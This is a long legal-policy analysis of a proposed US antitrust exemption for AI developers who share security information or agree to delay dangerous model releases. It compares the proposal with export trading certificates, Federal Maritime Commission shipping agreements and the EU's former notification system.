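Tim Schnabel and Crane argue for the bill in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They disclose that the Law Reform Institute supports the bill and advised its sponsors' offices on it. Schnabel is the Institute's president, and he and Crane developed a proposal on the subject through it in 2025.

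They argue mainly that companies need to be able to talk to each other quickly. A researcher at one company may find a weakness that also affects other companies' models, and hostile actors may exploit it before anyone can get permission to discuss it. Business review letters and FTC opinions take too long. The 1993 Act generally does not help because much of this cooperation happens without a formal contract. In-house lawyers, unsure of the law, tell researchers not to call their counterparts at other companies.

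Schnabel and Crane give distillation as their example. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. He also said distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six.

They extend the argument to delays. A company might at first limit a new model to trusted partners so that foreign laboratories cannot distil it. This works poorly if a competitor sells a comparable model to everyone, because the laboratories could distil that one instead, so the companies would have to delay wider release together. They would also have to act together if several of them want to give the government more than the 30 days of voluntary early access that a recent executive order asks for, but each fears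 falling behind its competitors by offering it alone.

They think guidance from the agencies would help but would not be enough. They cite cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the FTC issued a reassuring statement in April 2014, but Congress still found it necessary to pass a statute in December 2015.

The case for the bill is persuasive for sharing information but weaker for agreed delays. A warning about an attack in progress may be useless within days, so even a quick approval procedure would be too slow. An authority could review the 60-day agreement, however, before any model fails the test. The evidence that antitrust law is the obstacle to cooperation comes largely from the companies, including off-the-record remarks by their employees. Schnabel and Crane concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also hold cooperation back. The cybersecurity precedent supports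 only half of the bill, because the 2015 Act protects sharing and assistance but does not address agreements between competitors to withhold products.

### What could go wrong

Under the bill, the companies that dominate an industry could stop selling something after filing a notice that nobody has to answer. Schnabel and Crane think abuse is highly unlikely, given the burden of proof, the notice and the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction. But apart from the notice, these safeguards work only after the delay has begun, and private suits depend on somebody finding out about the delay. If the companies didn't publicize their agreement and the notice was secret, customers would have much less information than the plaintiffs in *Buist* had. Under the 1993 Act, customers can at least learn from the Federal Register who is cooperating with whom.

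The bill also does not limit the delay to what the danger requires. It sets no maximum length and no expiry date for the exemption, and the companies need not show that a milder measure would have failed. A 600-day delay would face the same test as a 60-day one. A plaintiff could argue that the extra 540 days prove a commercial motive, which would make proportionality indirectly relevant, but the court would be ruling on the motive, not on how long the delay should be.

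The ban on market allocation has a gap as well. The sponsors' summary lists price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts among the practices that stay illegal, but the corresponding clause in the bill refers only to the sharing of information and assistance. Competitors who organized a limited release, with each company serving different trusted customers, might therefore claim that dividing up the customers was part of the limit. Price-fixing would be hard to pass off as a way of limiting AI for security reasons.

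The objection from the developers' side is nearly the opposite, that the bill protects them too little. Whether a company acted exclusively for security is a question of fact, and courts often leave such questions to trial. The companies could spend years producing documents before they learned whether they were exempt. Frontier developers also profit from staying ahead, so almost any delay will help one of them commercially. A general counsel could not promise the board that a jury would find that benefit insubstantial. Advance approval takes longer to get, but it would resolve more of this uncertainty.

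The Trump administration was responding to the companies' request to Congress and federal regulators when it spoke of "moat-digging", meaning the use of regulation to keep rivals out, according to Law360. That request may be broader than the bill, but the Justice Department, which would receive the notices, is part of the same administration.

### From a draft to the defence bill

The proposal began as the Law Reform Institute's draft of May 2025, which Felstead quotes and supports. The draft exempted only the exchange of information or assistance about the risks of frontier models, and it let the Justice Department and the FTC seek injunctions against anticompetitive conduct. The exemption he quotes does not mention delay agreements.

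In June 2026, Latta offered an amendment to the House's annual defence bill that required notice to the FTC as well as to the Attorney General (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It gave both far more power than the July bill does. If either determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", the companies would have had no exemption. That would have kept competition in the test, but it would also have made the companies' protection depend on an official's later opinion. The July bill removed the FTC's role and requires the Attorney General to go to court, where the test is the effect on risk rather than the effect on competition.

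Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, which makes it attractive to attach proposals that might never get a vote alone. On 13 July, Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment to the Senate's version, the first of 108 filed that day, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). The sponsors and the date suggest that it contained the antitrust proposal. The Senate ordered it to lie on the table, which leaves an amendment available without a vote. The stand-alone bill followed ten days later.

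Gold reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, although the headline was only that they had sought one. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In early December Congress was still deciding what the final bill should contain. The AI exemption does not appear to have become law, either as part of the defence bill or on its own.

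## How does an Export Trading Company Act certificate work?

Under the Export Trading Company Act of 1982, American exporters who want to act together abroad can get limited antitrust protection by describing their plan to the Commerce Department, which can issue a certificate of review only if the Attorney General concurs. The certificate bars treble damages and nearly all government antitrust suits over the conduct it describes. The exporters get an official decision first, whereas under the July bill AI developers would decide for themselves whether a delay qualified for the exemption, and a court might disagree years later. AI developers could use much of the Act's procedure, but its legal test would suit them badly because Congress wrote it for agreements that mostly hurt buyers in other countries.

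### The exemption before 1982

The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 had already exempted export associations from the Sherman Act, as long as they did not restrain trade at home or the exports of American competitors. They had to register with the FTC, but they could still be sued, and a court would then decide after the fact whether the exemption applied. Judge Gibbons (1987) explained in *Horizons International, Inc. and Kenchem, Inc. v. Baldrige* that Congress set out to fix this in 1982. In 1979 a national commission had recommended repealing the old exemption because it had never done much for exports in more than sixty years. The commission also wrote that the associations had in common "their pursuit of traditional cartel activities".

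Congress was more worried about the trade deficit. It found in the *Export Trading Company Act of 1982* that tens of thousands of small and medium-sized businesses made exportable goods but did not export them. According to *Economic Impact of the U.S. Export Trading Company Act*, legislators also feared Japanese competitors, whose government encouraged them to cooperate.

The House wanted the Attorney General to issue binding opinions on export plans. The Senate preferred the Commerce Department, which promotes exports. They compromised by having Commerce issue the certificates and giving the Attorney General a veto.

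### From filing to decision

Any American company, association or resident can apply, and foreign companies can join as members. The International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the programme, includes the application regulations in its *Export Trading Company Act*. Applicants must supply two years of domestic and export sales for each member, an estimate of total American sales by all companies, and a description of each joint activity they propose, with the antitrust concern it raises. They must also disclose any exchange of information about domestic prices or production, and say whether they expect the goods to come back to the United States. They can attach a draft of the certificate they want.

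Commerce has five working days to check that the application is complete. The main deadlines, from the U.S. Code's *Export trade promotion duties of Secretary of Commerce* and the regulations, then run from the day it accepts the file:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 7 | Commerce sends the application to the Attorney General |
| Day 10 | Commerce publishes a notice in the Federal Register |
| 20 days after the notice | Public comments close |
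| Day 60 | Commerce sends the Attorney General a proposed certificate |
| Day 80 | Last day for the Attorney General to object, with reasons |
| Day 90 | Commerce decides |

If the Attorney General has not objected by day 80, the regulations treat that as concurrence. But the applicant does not automatically get a certificate if Commerce misses its own deadline on day 90. The count of days pauses whenever Commerce or the Justice Department asks for more information, and the applicant can agree to 30 extra days.

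An applicant with a special need, such as a bidding deadline, can ask for expedited treatment. If both departments agree, Commerce decides within 45 days of granting the request, but no sooner than 30 days after the notice appears.

If Commerce refuses a certificate, it must give reasons. The applicant has 30 days to ask for reconsideration, and Commerce must answer within another 30, but it needs the Attorney General's agreement to reverse its refusal. Anyone aggrieved by a decision, including a competitor who objects to a certificate, has 30 days to challenge it in a federal district court.

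Applying for a certificate carries less risk than requesting a business review letter. An antitrust plaintiff cannot use a refusal as evidence, and a rejected applicant can demand its documents back. Commerce refuses few applications because companies usually withdraw the weak ones, as John Sullivan, then the department's general counsel, explained at the Antitrust Modernization Commission's *Public Hearing* (2005).

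### Four standards that leave out foreign buyers

To get a certificate, applicants must establish that their plan will:

1. neither substantially reduce competition or restrain trade within the United States, nor substantially restrain a competitor's exports
2. not unreasonably raise, lower or stabilise American prices for the kind of goods they export
3. not involve unfair methods of competition against other exporters of those goods
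4. include nothing that they could reasonably expect to bring the exported goods back for sale in the United States.

If a group of American nut companies agree to charge German bakeries 10 per cent more, the bakeries' losses don't count under any of these standards. The agreement fails them only if it also affects the American market or harms other exporters. At the 2005 hearing, one commissioner suggested to Sullivan that six of the country's ten largest corporations could use a certificate to raise prices in Bolivia or Bulgaria. Sullivan agreed that they could if the plan had no effect in the United States, but added that foreign antitrust authorities could still act.

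He also argued that the programme increases competition abroad by bringing in small companies that could not export alone. That may well be true of many members, but applicants don't have to show this or any other benefit. Commerce must issue a certificate to anyone who meets the four standards. Officials don't have to weigh gains against losses, which makes a 90-day limit more realistic.

Competitors who meet to set export prices could still harm the American market if they start discussing domestic prices. According to the guidelines in the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act*, the departments judge that risk by first treating the members as if they had merged. If 20 firms of about equal size share the American market and four of them apply, the departments can end their analysis there. In a concentrated market, they also ask whether new firms could enter easily,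 whether large buyers could resist a price rise, and whether the members have coordinated before. They may then limit what the members can tell one another.

### What the certificate protects

A certificate covers only the conduct and companies it specifies. Nobody can bring a criminal or civil case against those companies for that conduct under federal or state antitrust law, with two exceptions set out in the U.S. Code's *Judicial review; admissibility*.

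The Attorney General can seek an injunction against conduct that threatens "clear and irreparable harm to the national interest". Anyone injured by the certified conduct can also sue on the ground that it does not meet the four standards. The plaintiff can win an injunction, actual damages, interest and legal costs, but not treble damages. The court must presume that conduct within the certificate meets the standards, so the plaintiff has to prove otherwise. If the court finds that the conduct meets them, the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal costs, even if the claim was reasonable. The 1993 Act on joint research has a more lenient costs rule for plaintiffs who lose.

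These rules can make a lawsuit unprofitable. Suppose a rival exporter has lost $10 million and has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and the defence will cost $3 million. Without a certificate, the claim is worth $6 million on average, which is 20 per cent of $30 million in triple damages. With a certificate, the rival can expect to win $2 million (20 per cent of $10 million) and pay $2.4 million in defence costs (80 per cent of $3 million), so it loses $400,000 on average by suing, before interest and its own legal fees. The presumption would lower its chance of winning further.

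Sullivan testified that nobody had ever successfully challenged certified conduct. When a commissioner suggested that single damages and the rule on legal fees might explain this, Sullivan did not disagree, but attributed it more to the departments' scrutiny of applications.

Companies that act outside the terms of their certificate face ordinary antitrust law, including treble damages. A certificate obtained by fraud is void from the start, and no certificate protects against foreign law.

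### The almond growers' certificate

The California Almond Export Association applied on 4 October 1999 with 22 members, including Blue Diamond and Dole. In the notice of its application, the International Trade Administration's *Export Trade Certificate of Review* (1999), the association asked permission to:

- set prices and minimum prices for almonds sold abroad
- agree on the quantities to sell
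- divide foreign countries and customers among the members
- refuse to sell to particular customers or countries
- exchange information about export sales, costs and customers' credit.

Most of that would be a textbook cartel in the domestic market. The proposed conditions were meant to limit it to exports. Members could not intentionally tell one another their domestic prices, costs, inventories or production capacity, with exceptions for information already public, genuine sales negotiations and the administration of a federal almond programme. Participation was voluntary. Each member had to decide alone how many almonds to make available for export, and the association could not demand a minimum.

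Commerce issued the certificate on 27 December, 84 days after the application, according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Trade Certificate of Review* (2001). It was still in force in 2025, when the association asked to add two companies, remove one and correct three names. Going by the dates in the International Trade Administration's *Export Trade Certificate of Review* (2025), Commerce took the full 90 days, because an amendment goes through the same procedure as a new application. But an approved amendment takes effect from the day the applicant submitted it, so the new members were also protected during those 90 days.

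### The challenge to the chlorine exporters

In November 1984, four chemical manufacturers applied for a certificate to export chlorine and caustic soda together. They asked for expedited treatment but dropped the request when the Justice Department said it could not finish in time. Two trading companies, Horizons and Kenchem, did not comment on the application, but sued within a month after the certificate was issued in January 1985. They alleged that the manufacturers belonged to a price-fixing conspiracy in the United States.

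The trial judge let the traders gather evidence from the companies, and in January 1986 cancelled the certificate and told the departments to consider what the traders had found. The appeals court reversed this in 1987. Gibbons held that a court reviewing a certificate must ordinarily judge whether the departments' decision was arbitrary or unlawful using only the information they had when they made it. A judge could not send the departments a different file to consider, because that would undo the short deadlines Congress had set.

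According to the file, both American markets were highly concentrated, but the four companies together had only 14 per cent of one and 11 per cent of the other. If they had merged, the standard measure of concentration, which adds up the squares of every firm's market share, would have risen by 140 points for caustic soda and 93 for chlorine. Commerce thought an increase of that size would not give them control of American prices. It still required a lawyer to attend and keep a record whenever members discussed prices. The Justice Department had sent no written recommendation, and the court accepted this as concurrence.

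The traders could still have sued the manufacturers themselves. Gibbons explained that the court in such a case hears new evidence and owes the departments no particular deference beyond the presumption. The companies therefore had a good deal of protection, but a judge could still re-examine whether the four standards were met.

### How many companies use it

The programme has stayed small. By October 1985, 57 companies had certificates, according to *Export Promotion* (1986), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. In 2005 there were roughly 80 holders, covering about 3,000 companies, and Commerce was issuing six or seven new certificates a year. In 2024 Commerce counted 69 holders and expected about nine applications a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *Supporting Statement*. These figures cover current holders, not all certificates issued since 1982. An application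 takes an estimated 32 hours to prepare, and Commerce charges no fee.

Typical certificate holders are trade associations, farm cooperatives, export companies and bodies linked to ports or local governments, according to the International Trade Administration's *Export Trading Company Act FAQ*. Pecan shellers have a certificate, and so do independent film companies. Sullivan said that large companies in concentrated markets would not pass the review.

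It is hard to tell whether the certificates increase exports. *The Impact of United States Antitrust Law on the Balance of Trade* (Goldsweig, Enborg and Walton, 1982) predicted little improvement, since companies had shown little interest in earlier exemptions. In 1986 GAO found that exports under the certificates had not yet been significant, which it blamed partly on the strong dollar. Some holders said that a certificate attracted business and made them look legitimate. By 2005 Commerce credited the programme with $10 billion to $15 billion of exports a year. But members would presumably have exported some of those goods anyway, and GAO had warned that the Act's own effect might be impossible to measure.

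### Could it work for the 60-day agreement?

A, B and C could not get a certificate for their agreement today, because it covers sales within the United States. They might have a better case for a certificate if they agreed to withhold a dangerous model only from foreigners, since the Act covers exports of data-based services. Even that agreement could conflict with a standard condition, described by Sullivan, that forbids certificate holders to restrict output. It would also do little for safety if people in the United States could still use the model to make a weapon.

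If Congress dropped the export requirement and kept the four standards, the agreement would fail the first standard, because it makes B's American customers wait for its new model. It might also fail the second, because A could find it easier to keep the prices of its existing models high while B's new model is off the market. If the three developers had 30, 25 and 20 per cent of the American market, treating them as merged would raise the measure of concentration by 3,700 points, compared with 140 for the caustic soda companies.

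Congress would need different standards. Purely as an illustration, it could require the developers to establish that their agreement will:

1. delay only models that reach a set level of danger, or closely comparable ones, and probably reduce the risk of a biological attack even if other developers do not join
2. last no longer than the developers need to add safeguards, and never more than 60 days without a new decision
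3. involve no agreement on prices or customers, no exchange of commercial information beyond the fact that a model has failed, and no unfair disadvantage to other developers
4. prevent more harm to the American public than it causes to American customers.

The Antitrust Division could check the third standard much as it checks export certificates, and could require a lawyer to be present. The first two need technical judgement. The fourth requires a comparison that nobody has to make under the 1982 Act. If the delay costs B's subscribers $100 million and an attack would do $100 billion of damage, the delay must lower the probability of an attack by more than one in 1,000 to be worthwhile. It is hard to imagine a test result that would show whether the true reduction was one in 500 or one in 5,000.

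Congress could leave out the fourth standard and disregard customers' losses, as the July bill does. Those losses were easier to ignore in 1982 because most of the customers were abroad. With AI, the customers would be American subscribers and businesses, and the developers' strongest argument would be that the delay protects everyone, including people who never use AI.

The procedure would be easier to adapt to AI safety agreements. Customers and competitors would learn of the agreement from a public notice, which the July bill does not provide. A ninety-day review is tolerable if the developers apply before any model fails. If they later need a new test, they could start using it immediately because amendments can be backdated, but they would be acting at their own risk until the departments approved the amendment.

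The rules on lawsuits would need more thought. With a certificate modelled on the 1982 Act, B's subscribers could recover their actual losses only if they proved that the agreement did not meet the standards. If their claim failed, they would owe the developers' legal costs. A chemical trader can weigh that risk, but few subscribers would risk paying those costs over a five-dollar loss.

A judge hearing the subscribers' claim could also redo the comparison in the fourth standard with new evidence and reach a different result from the departments. In an export case, the court can at least look at what happened to American prices. In the 60-day case, the benefit is preventing an attack, and the developers could not easily prove that the delay did so. Congress could reduce the risk of a different result by limiting the court to the evidence the departments had when they issued the certificate.

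## How does the Federal Maritime Commission handle shipping agreements?

Shipping lines can get an exemption from federal antitrust law without any official decision, whereas exporters get no protection until the Commerce Department issues a certificate. Shipping lines file an agreement with the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), an independent agency that regulates shipping between the United States and other countries. The agreement and its exemption normally take effect about 45 days later. If the FMC thinks the agreement will harm competition, it has to go to court to stop it, and it has never taken a shipping line to court for that reason.

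### What carriers agree on

In this industry, a carrier is a shipping line, and a shipper is a customer with cargo to send. Suppose a container ship takes six weeks to sail from Shanghai to Los Angeles and back, so a weekly service needs six ships. A carrier with three ships can offer a departure only every two weeks. If two such carriers put their ships on one schedule, each can sell space on a weekly service. Alliances extend this arrangement to many routes.

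Shippers gain more frequent sailings, and the carriers fill more of each ship. But two carriers that already had six ships each could use the same kind of agreement to run a total of six instead of twelve, and shippers would probably pay more for the remaining space.

Besides sharing ships, carriers can file agreements under *Title 46* of the U.S. Code to fix rates, pool revenues, divide up ports, limit the volume of cargo or "control, regulate, or prevent competition" in international shipping. For most of the twentieth century, carriers formed price-fixing groups called conferences. Congress weakened these in 1998 by making it easier for a carrier to sign a confidential contract with an individual shipper. Carriers' agreements can no longer stop a member from negotiating such contracts, and any joint guidelines on them must be voluntary.

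Most of today's shipping agreements concern ships, schedules and information, according to *Prepared Statement of Erika M. Douglas* (Douglas, 2026), a Temple University law professor's testimony to a House subcommittee. The FMC has about 360 agreements on file. It estimates that three alliances together hold between 89 and 95 per cent of American imports and exports on the Atlantic and Pacific routes. The three leading alliances had about 30 per cent of container shipping between 1996 and 2011, but that figure is for the worldwide market, so the two are not directly comparable.

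### From approval to filing

Meade explains in *The Antitrust Exemption in the U.S. Shipping Act* that, under the Shipping Act of 1916, carriers were exempt from antitrust law only if the regulator approved their agreement. In *FMC v. Svenska Amerika Linien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the FMC's rule that carriers seeking approval had to justify restraints that conflicted with antitrust policy, for example by showing a serious transportation need or an important public benefit. Carriers complained that approval was slow and uncertain.

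The Shipping Act of 1984 reversed both the default and the burden of proof. Carriers must still file a true copy of their agreement, or a detailed memorandum if it is oral. Within seven days of filing, the FMC sends a notice to the Federal Register and asks interested people for information. It must reject a filing that lacks the required contents. Otherwise, under the U.S. Code, the agreement takes effect on the 45th day after filing or the 30th day after the notice appears, whichever is later.

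The FMC can stop this waiting period once by asking the carriers for more information. A new 45-day period begins when the FMC has received all the answers, or when the carriers have sent what they are willing to send and explained why they are withholding the rest. Only a federal court can extend the second period, after the FMC shows that the carriers have substantially failed to answer.

To block an agreement on competition grounds, the FMC must sue in the federal district court in Washington. It has to prove three things:

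- the agreement is likely to reduce competition
- the reduction in competition is likely to raise the cost of transport or worsen the service
- the increase in cost or loss of service is unreasonable.

On a newer ground, the FMC can also sue over agreements that substantially lessen competition in the market for certain services that carriers buy. Under the U.S. Code, a lawsuit is the FMC's "sole remedy" on either ground, and shippers cannot join the case. The FMC can sue at any time, even after the agreement has taken effect. It can cancel an agreement itself only for other reasons, such as a breach of the Act's other rules.

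### What the immunity covers

Once an agreement is in effect, neither the Justice Department nor the FTC can bring an antitrust case over it, and private plaintiffs cannot claim treble damages. The immunity also covers conduct that the carriers had a reasonable basis to think the agreement allowed. If an agency or court later removes the immunity, the U.S. Code preserves it for the period before that decision. Under this rule, three AI developers who lost their clearance on day 30 of an agreed 60-day delay would not be liable under antitrust law for the first month.

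Another clause protects carriers even when they break the Shipping Act. It bars private plaintiffs from recovering damages under federal antitrust law for conduct that the Act prohibits, such as operating under an agreement that should have been filed but wasn't. Several shipping lines that carry cars and farm machinery secretly fixed prices without filing an agreement. The Justice Department won fines of more than $230 million and several prison terms, as Douglas notes. But when customers sued, a federal appeals court held in *In re Vehicle Carrier Services Antitrust Litigation* (2017) that the clause barred their federal antitrust claims. Customers can instead ask the FMC to order compensation, which the Act calls reparations.

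### The Gemini filing

On 31 May 2024, Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd, two of the largest container lines, filed the Gemini Cooperation Agreement to share ships on routes between the United States and Asia, the Middle East and Europe. Worldwide, the cooperation would run 27 to 29 main services with more than 300 ships, according to Holland & Knight (2024). Maersk was to supply 60 per cent of the capacity.

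The Gemini agreement would have taken effect on 15 July. Three days earlier, the FMC asked for more information because the filing was not detailed enough for a full analysis of the agreement's effects on competition, according to the FMC's *FMC Issues Request for Additional Information Regarding Gemini Agreement* (2024). The questions are confidential, but the FMC later said that it wanted the data for an economic analysis. The FMC's *Notice of Request for Additional Information* (2024) gave the public 15 days to comment.

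The carriers called the request "fairly standard" and noted that they did not plan to start until February 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *FMC Defers Approval of Maersk Hapag Cooperation for Competitive Review* (2024). They answered on 26 July, which started the second 45-day period, and the agreement took effect on 9 September. The Federal Maritime Commission said only that it had not decided to seek an injunction "at this time" and would monitor the carriers closely (*Gemini Cooperation Agreement to Take Effect*, 2024).

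The process took 101 days, including the 14 days the carriers took to answer. They had good reason to answer quickly, because the clock restarted only when they did. The wait did them little harm because they had filed eight months before the launch.

In *Statement of Commissioners Carl W. Bentzel and Max M. Vekich*, the two commissioners wrote that letting Gemini take effect reflected their frustration at having about 90 days in total to collect extensive data, analyse it and obtain an injunction, rather than their view of its impact on competition. They supported a bill by Representative John Garamendi that would have let the FMC block an agreement itself and allowed third parties to take part in the proceedings. Congress did not pass it.

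Ten years earlier, the FMC had also allowed P3, an alliance of Maersk, MSC and CMA CGM. The FMC had concluded that P3 was unlikely to unreasonably raise costs or reduce service, according to Supply Chain Management Review's *The Federal Maritime Commission Acknowledges China’s objection to P3 Alliance*. China then objected, and the alliance never began operating.

### The only lawsuit

The FMC appears to have used its power to sue only once, against the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which compete for cargo. The ports had filed an agreement to discuss environmental programmes. They then banned the oldest diesel trucks and charged cargo owners $35 for each 20-foot container carried on certain older trucks. Los Angeles also required trucking companies to replace independent drivers with employees. The FMC sued in October 2008, objecting to the employee rule and to differences between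 the ports' fees and subsidies. Its economist estimated the cost at several billion dollars by 2025.

In *Federal Maritime Commission v. City of Los Angeles* (2009), Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused the FMC a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that almost 800 trucking companies had signed up to serve Los Angeles and that new ones could enter easily. Transport might become more expensive, but probably because of the cost of clean trucks rather than a loss of competition. The two ports also disagreed on the points that the FMC challenged, so it was hard to see how their agreement had reduced competition between them.

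Leon also held that the FMC had to meet the ordinary standard for a preliminary injunction. It had to show irreparable harm, and financial loss alone rarely qualifies. The court also had to consider the public interest, and Leon gave weight to the region's air pollution, which state authorities feared could cause hundreds of premature deaths. The ports could therefore use public health to keep their agreement in force while the case continued, although the engineers in 1978 could not use public safety to justify theirs under the Sherman Act. Two months later the FMC announced that it would drop the suit (Automotive Fleet, 2009).

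### Does the review protect shippers?

Some ocean shipping rates rose by as much as 1,000 per cent during the pandemic, according to a 2022 White House report that Douglas cites. Carriers' profit margins also grew sharply, and the White House worried that carriers were using market power to add surprise fees and refuse American exports.

The FMC's own fact-finding investigation, led by Commissioner Rebecca Dye, reached a different conclusion in May 2022. It attributed the high rates mainly to a surge in consumer demand and to congestion, and found that carriers were competing vigorously. This explanation is plausible partly because rates fell most of the way back by early 2023, while the same three alliances were still operating. So the alliances alone cannot explain the surge. They may still have made it worse, for example by making it easier for carriers to cancel sailings together, but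 that is hard to test without knowing what the carriers would have done separately.

The absence of lawsuits against carriers doesn't settle the question either. It could mean that the agreements are mostly harmless, that carriers change the worst terms when the FMC asks about them, or that the FMC cannot prove its case in the time available. Because the FMC's questions are confidential, outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Douglas argues that if carriers broke antitrust rules, the system would leave them unchecked, because the only agency with power over the agreements does not use it. She doesn't try to prove that carriers are breaking the rules.

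Carriers say vessel sharing helps them fill ships and offer more sailings, and point out that alliance members still compete for customers. Douglas accepts that sharing space may have these benefits, but worries that joint decisions about schedules and the number of ships can become a way to divide markets or hold back capacity. Ending the antitrust immunity would not make every shared ship illegal, since courts could judge many of these agreements under the rule of reason. In 2024, however, an appeals court found a similar scheduling agreement between two airlines unlawful. Bills to repeal all or part of the immunity were introduced in 1999, 2001 and 2023, but all failed.

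Congress instead regulated how carriers treat shippers. After American exporters complained widely that they could not get container space, the Ocean Shipping Reform Act of 2022 restricted unfair late fees and unreasonable refusals to carry cargo, but left the filing system in place. The World Shipping Council, a trade association whose members have about 90 per cent of the market, challenged the FMC's rule on refusals and lost in March 2026, according to Maritime Professional's *U.S. Court Upholds FMC Rule on Carrier Refusals to Deal* (2026).

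The FMC has been more active in cases against individual carriers. Jones Walker, a law firm, lists a $22.67 million penalty against MSC in January 2026 for billing and pricing violations, and an initial decision in April ordering another carrier, OOCL, to pay $45.6 million to the successor of the retailer Bed Bath & Beyond. Both were still open to further review. Such cases can compensate shippers or deter violations, but they don't address whether an alliance has left shippers with too few competing carriers.

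### Two disputes over what carriers filed

In 2020 the World Shipping Council filed an agreement that let its members discuss seven subjects, including safety, the environment and competition law. It took effect that November without a decision by the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC). The FMC opened an investigation in June 2025, and its *Order on Investigation* (2026) cancelled three of the agreement's seven parts, with 60 days' notice, because they concerned policy and trade association work rather than shipping operations. The Council had objected that the FMC raised no such concern in its earlier reviews.

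The FMC found that the parts on safety and the environment probably did belong in a filed agreement, because they related directly to running ships. It invited the carriers to submit new versions of them, with reasons. An earlier amendment had allowed the carriers to develop shared tools for detecting dangerous goods in containers. This is fairly close to AI developers sharing tests for dangerous capabilities, and it involved no agreement to carry less cargo.

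The second dispute is about an agreement that the FMC did not see. MSC and another carrier, ZIM, filed a cooperation agreement in November 2024. In September 2026 the FMC learned that they had signed a much more extensive agreement two years earlier, according to gCaptain's *FMC Launches Enforcement Action Against MSC and ZIM Over Undisclosed Shipping Agreement* (2026). One clause gave a right of first refusal over changes in the number of services. It appeared to the FMC that this let the carriers limit capacity together, as MarineLink's *FMC Questions MSC, ZIM Over Shipping Agreement Disclosures* (2026) reports.

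On 2 December 2026 the FMC ordered the two carriers to explain why it should not fine them. They have until 2 February 2027 to answer, and the FMC aims to decide by 1 July. It has not yet found a violation. If the carriers acted under terms they should have filed, they may lack immunity from a government antitrust case over that conduct. The bar on private damages could still protect them from shippers' claims.

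### If the 60-day agreement took effect by default

Suppose Congress gave AI developers a similar system, and A, B and C filed their agreement before any model had failed the test. If the reviewing agency did nothing for 45 days, B's subscribers would lose their possible $300 million claim.

If the agency objected, it would have to sue and prove that the delay was likely to cause an unreasonable loss of service by reducing competition. The loss of competition would be fairly easy to show, since B would be withholding a model that it could otherwise sell. Most of the argument would be about whether the loss of service was unreasonable, and the agency would know less about that than A, B and C, which would have much of the evidence about how dangerous their models were.

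Timing would further weaken the AI agency's position. The FMC waited more than five months for a first ruling in the ports case. If the AI agency sued on the day a 60-day delay began and the court took as long to rule, B's model would return to sale three months before the ruling. To prevent the delay, the agency would have to sue soon after the companies filed their agreement, when nobody yet knew which model would fail or how dangerous it would be.

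The 1984 Act makes the government both act first and prove its case, but Congress could separate these two requirements. It could let an agreement take effect on day 45 and still require the developers to justify the delay if the agency sued. The July bill already makes companies prove their purpose, although it has no waiting period. Congress could also let the agency block an agreement by its own order, subject to appeal in court. Garamendi proposed something close to this for shipping.

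If the danger is serious, a default in the developers' favour helps because a slow or understaffed agency cannot stop a useful safety agreement by ignoring it. But the same agency would also let through an agreement that mainly protected A's lead. Under the shipping rules, it could not limit the damage by clearing the agreement for only one year, because the FMC may not set a fixed term. An agreement built around a test for this year's models would stay in force until the developers ended it or the agency found grounds to challenge it.

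## Why did the European Union abandon its notification system?

American shipping lines can act on an agreement unless the regulator goes to court. Between 1962 and 2004, companies in Europe could file an agreement that restricted competition, but it was prohibited unless the European Commission, the executive body of what is now the EU, decided to exempt it. Lawyers call this a notification system, although it worked mainly by approval. Companies filed tens of thousands of agreements and the Commission formally decided very few, so in May 2004 the EU stopped taking notifications and left companies to judge for themselves whether their agreements were legal.

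### A prohibition with an exception

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is Europe's counterpart to Section 1 of the Sherman Act. (Its number was 85 until 1999 and 81 until 2009.) The first paragraph prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Under the second paragraph such agreements are void. The third contains an exception for an agreement that meets all of these conditions:

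1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It gives consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It contains no restriction that is not indispensable to achieving those aims.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

The exception in the third paragraph expressly allows for benefits, but only of the right kind, so the three AI developers might not be able to rely on the benefits of their 60-day agreement. The European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999) described the paragraph as a framework for economic assessment, not a way to set the competition rules aside for political reasons.

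The companies also need evidence. MasterCard defended the fees banks paid one another on card transactions by arguing that the fees increased use of the card system. According to the European Commission's *Report on the functioning of Regulation 1/2003* (2009), MasterCard offered no empirical proof, and the card schemes with the highest use per person had no such fees. The exception therefore did not apply. A, B and C would have to show that their delay reduces the risk of an attack, that the customers who wait share in the benefit, and that 60 days is no longer than necessary. They would also have to show that enough competition remains while they hold back comparable models, which could be difficult if they are the market leaders.

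### Why companies filed so much

The countries that negotiated the original treaty in the 1950s disagreed about who should apply the exception. German law required official authorisation for agreements between competitors, while French law let an exception apply automatically. The negotiators compromised by writing only that the prohibition may "be declared inapplicable", which left the choice to the Council, where the member states' governments vote.

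In the EEC Council's *Regulation No 17* (1962), the governments chose authorisation and gave the Commission sole power to grant the exception. National courts and authorities could apply the prohibition but not exempt anybody from it. This made some sense at the time because Italy and Luxembourg had no competition law, nobody was sure what the four conditions meant, and the Commission wanted to learn what companies were agreeing to.

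Notification was voluntary, but a lawyer would usually have recommended it. Most agreements could not get an exemption without it, and the Commission could backdate an exemption only to the day of filing. Filing also protected companies from fines for carrying out the agreement as they had described it. The Commission could withdraw this immunity before reaching a final decision, but rarely did. A company with an agreement of doubtful legality could therefore avoid the risk of a fine by filing a form, and it lost little if the Commission took years to answer.

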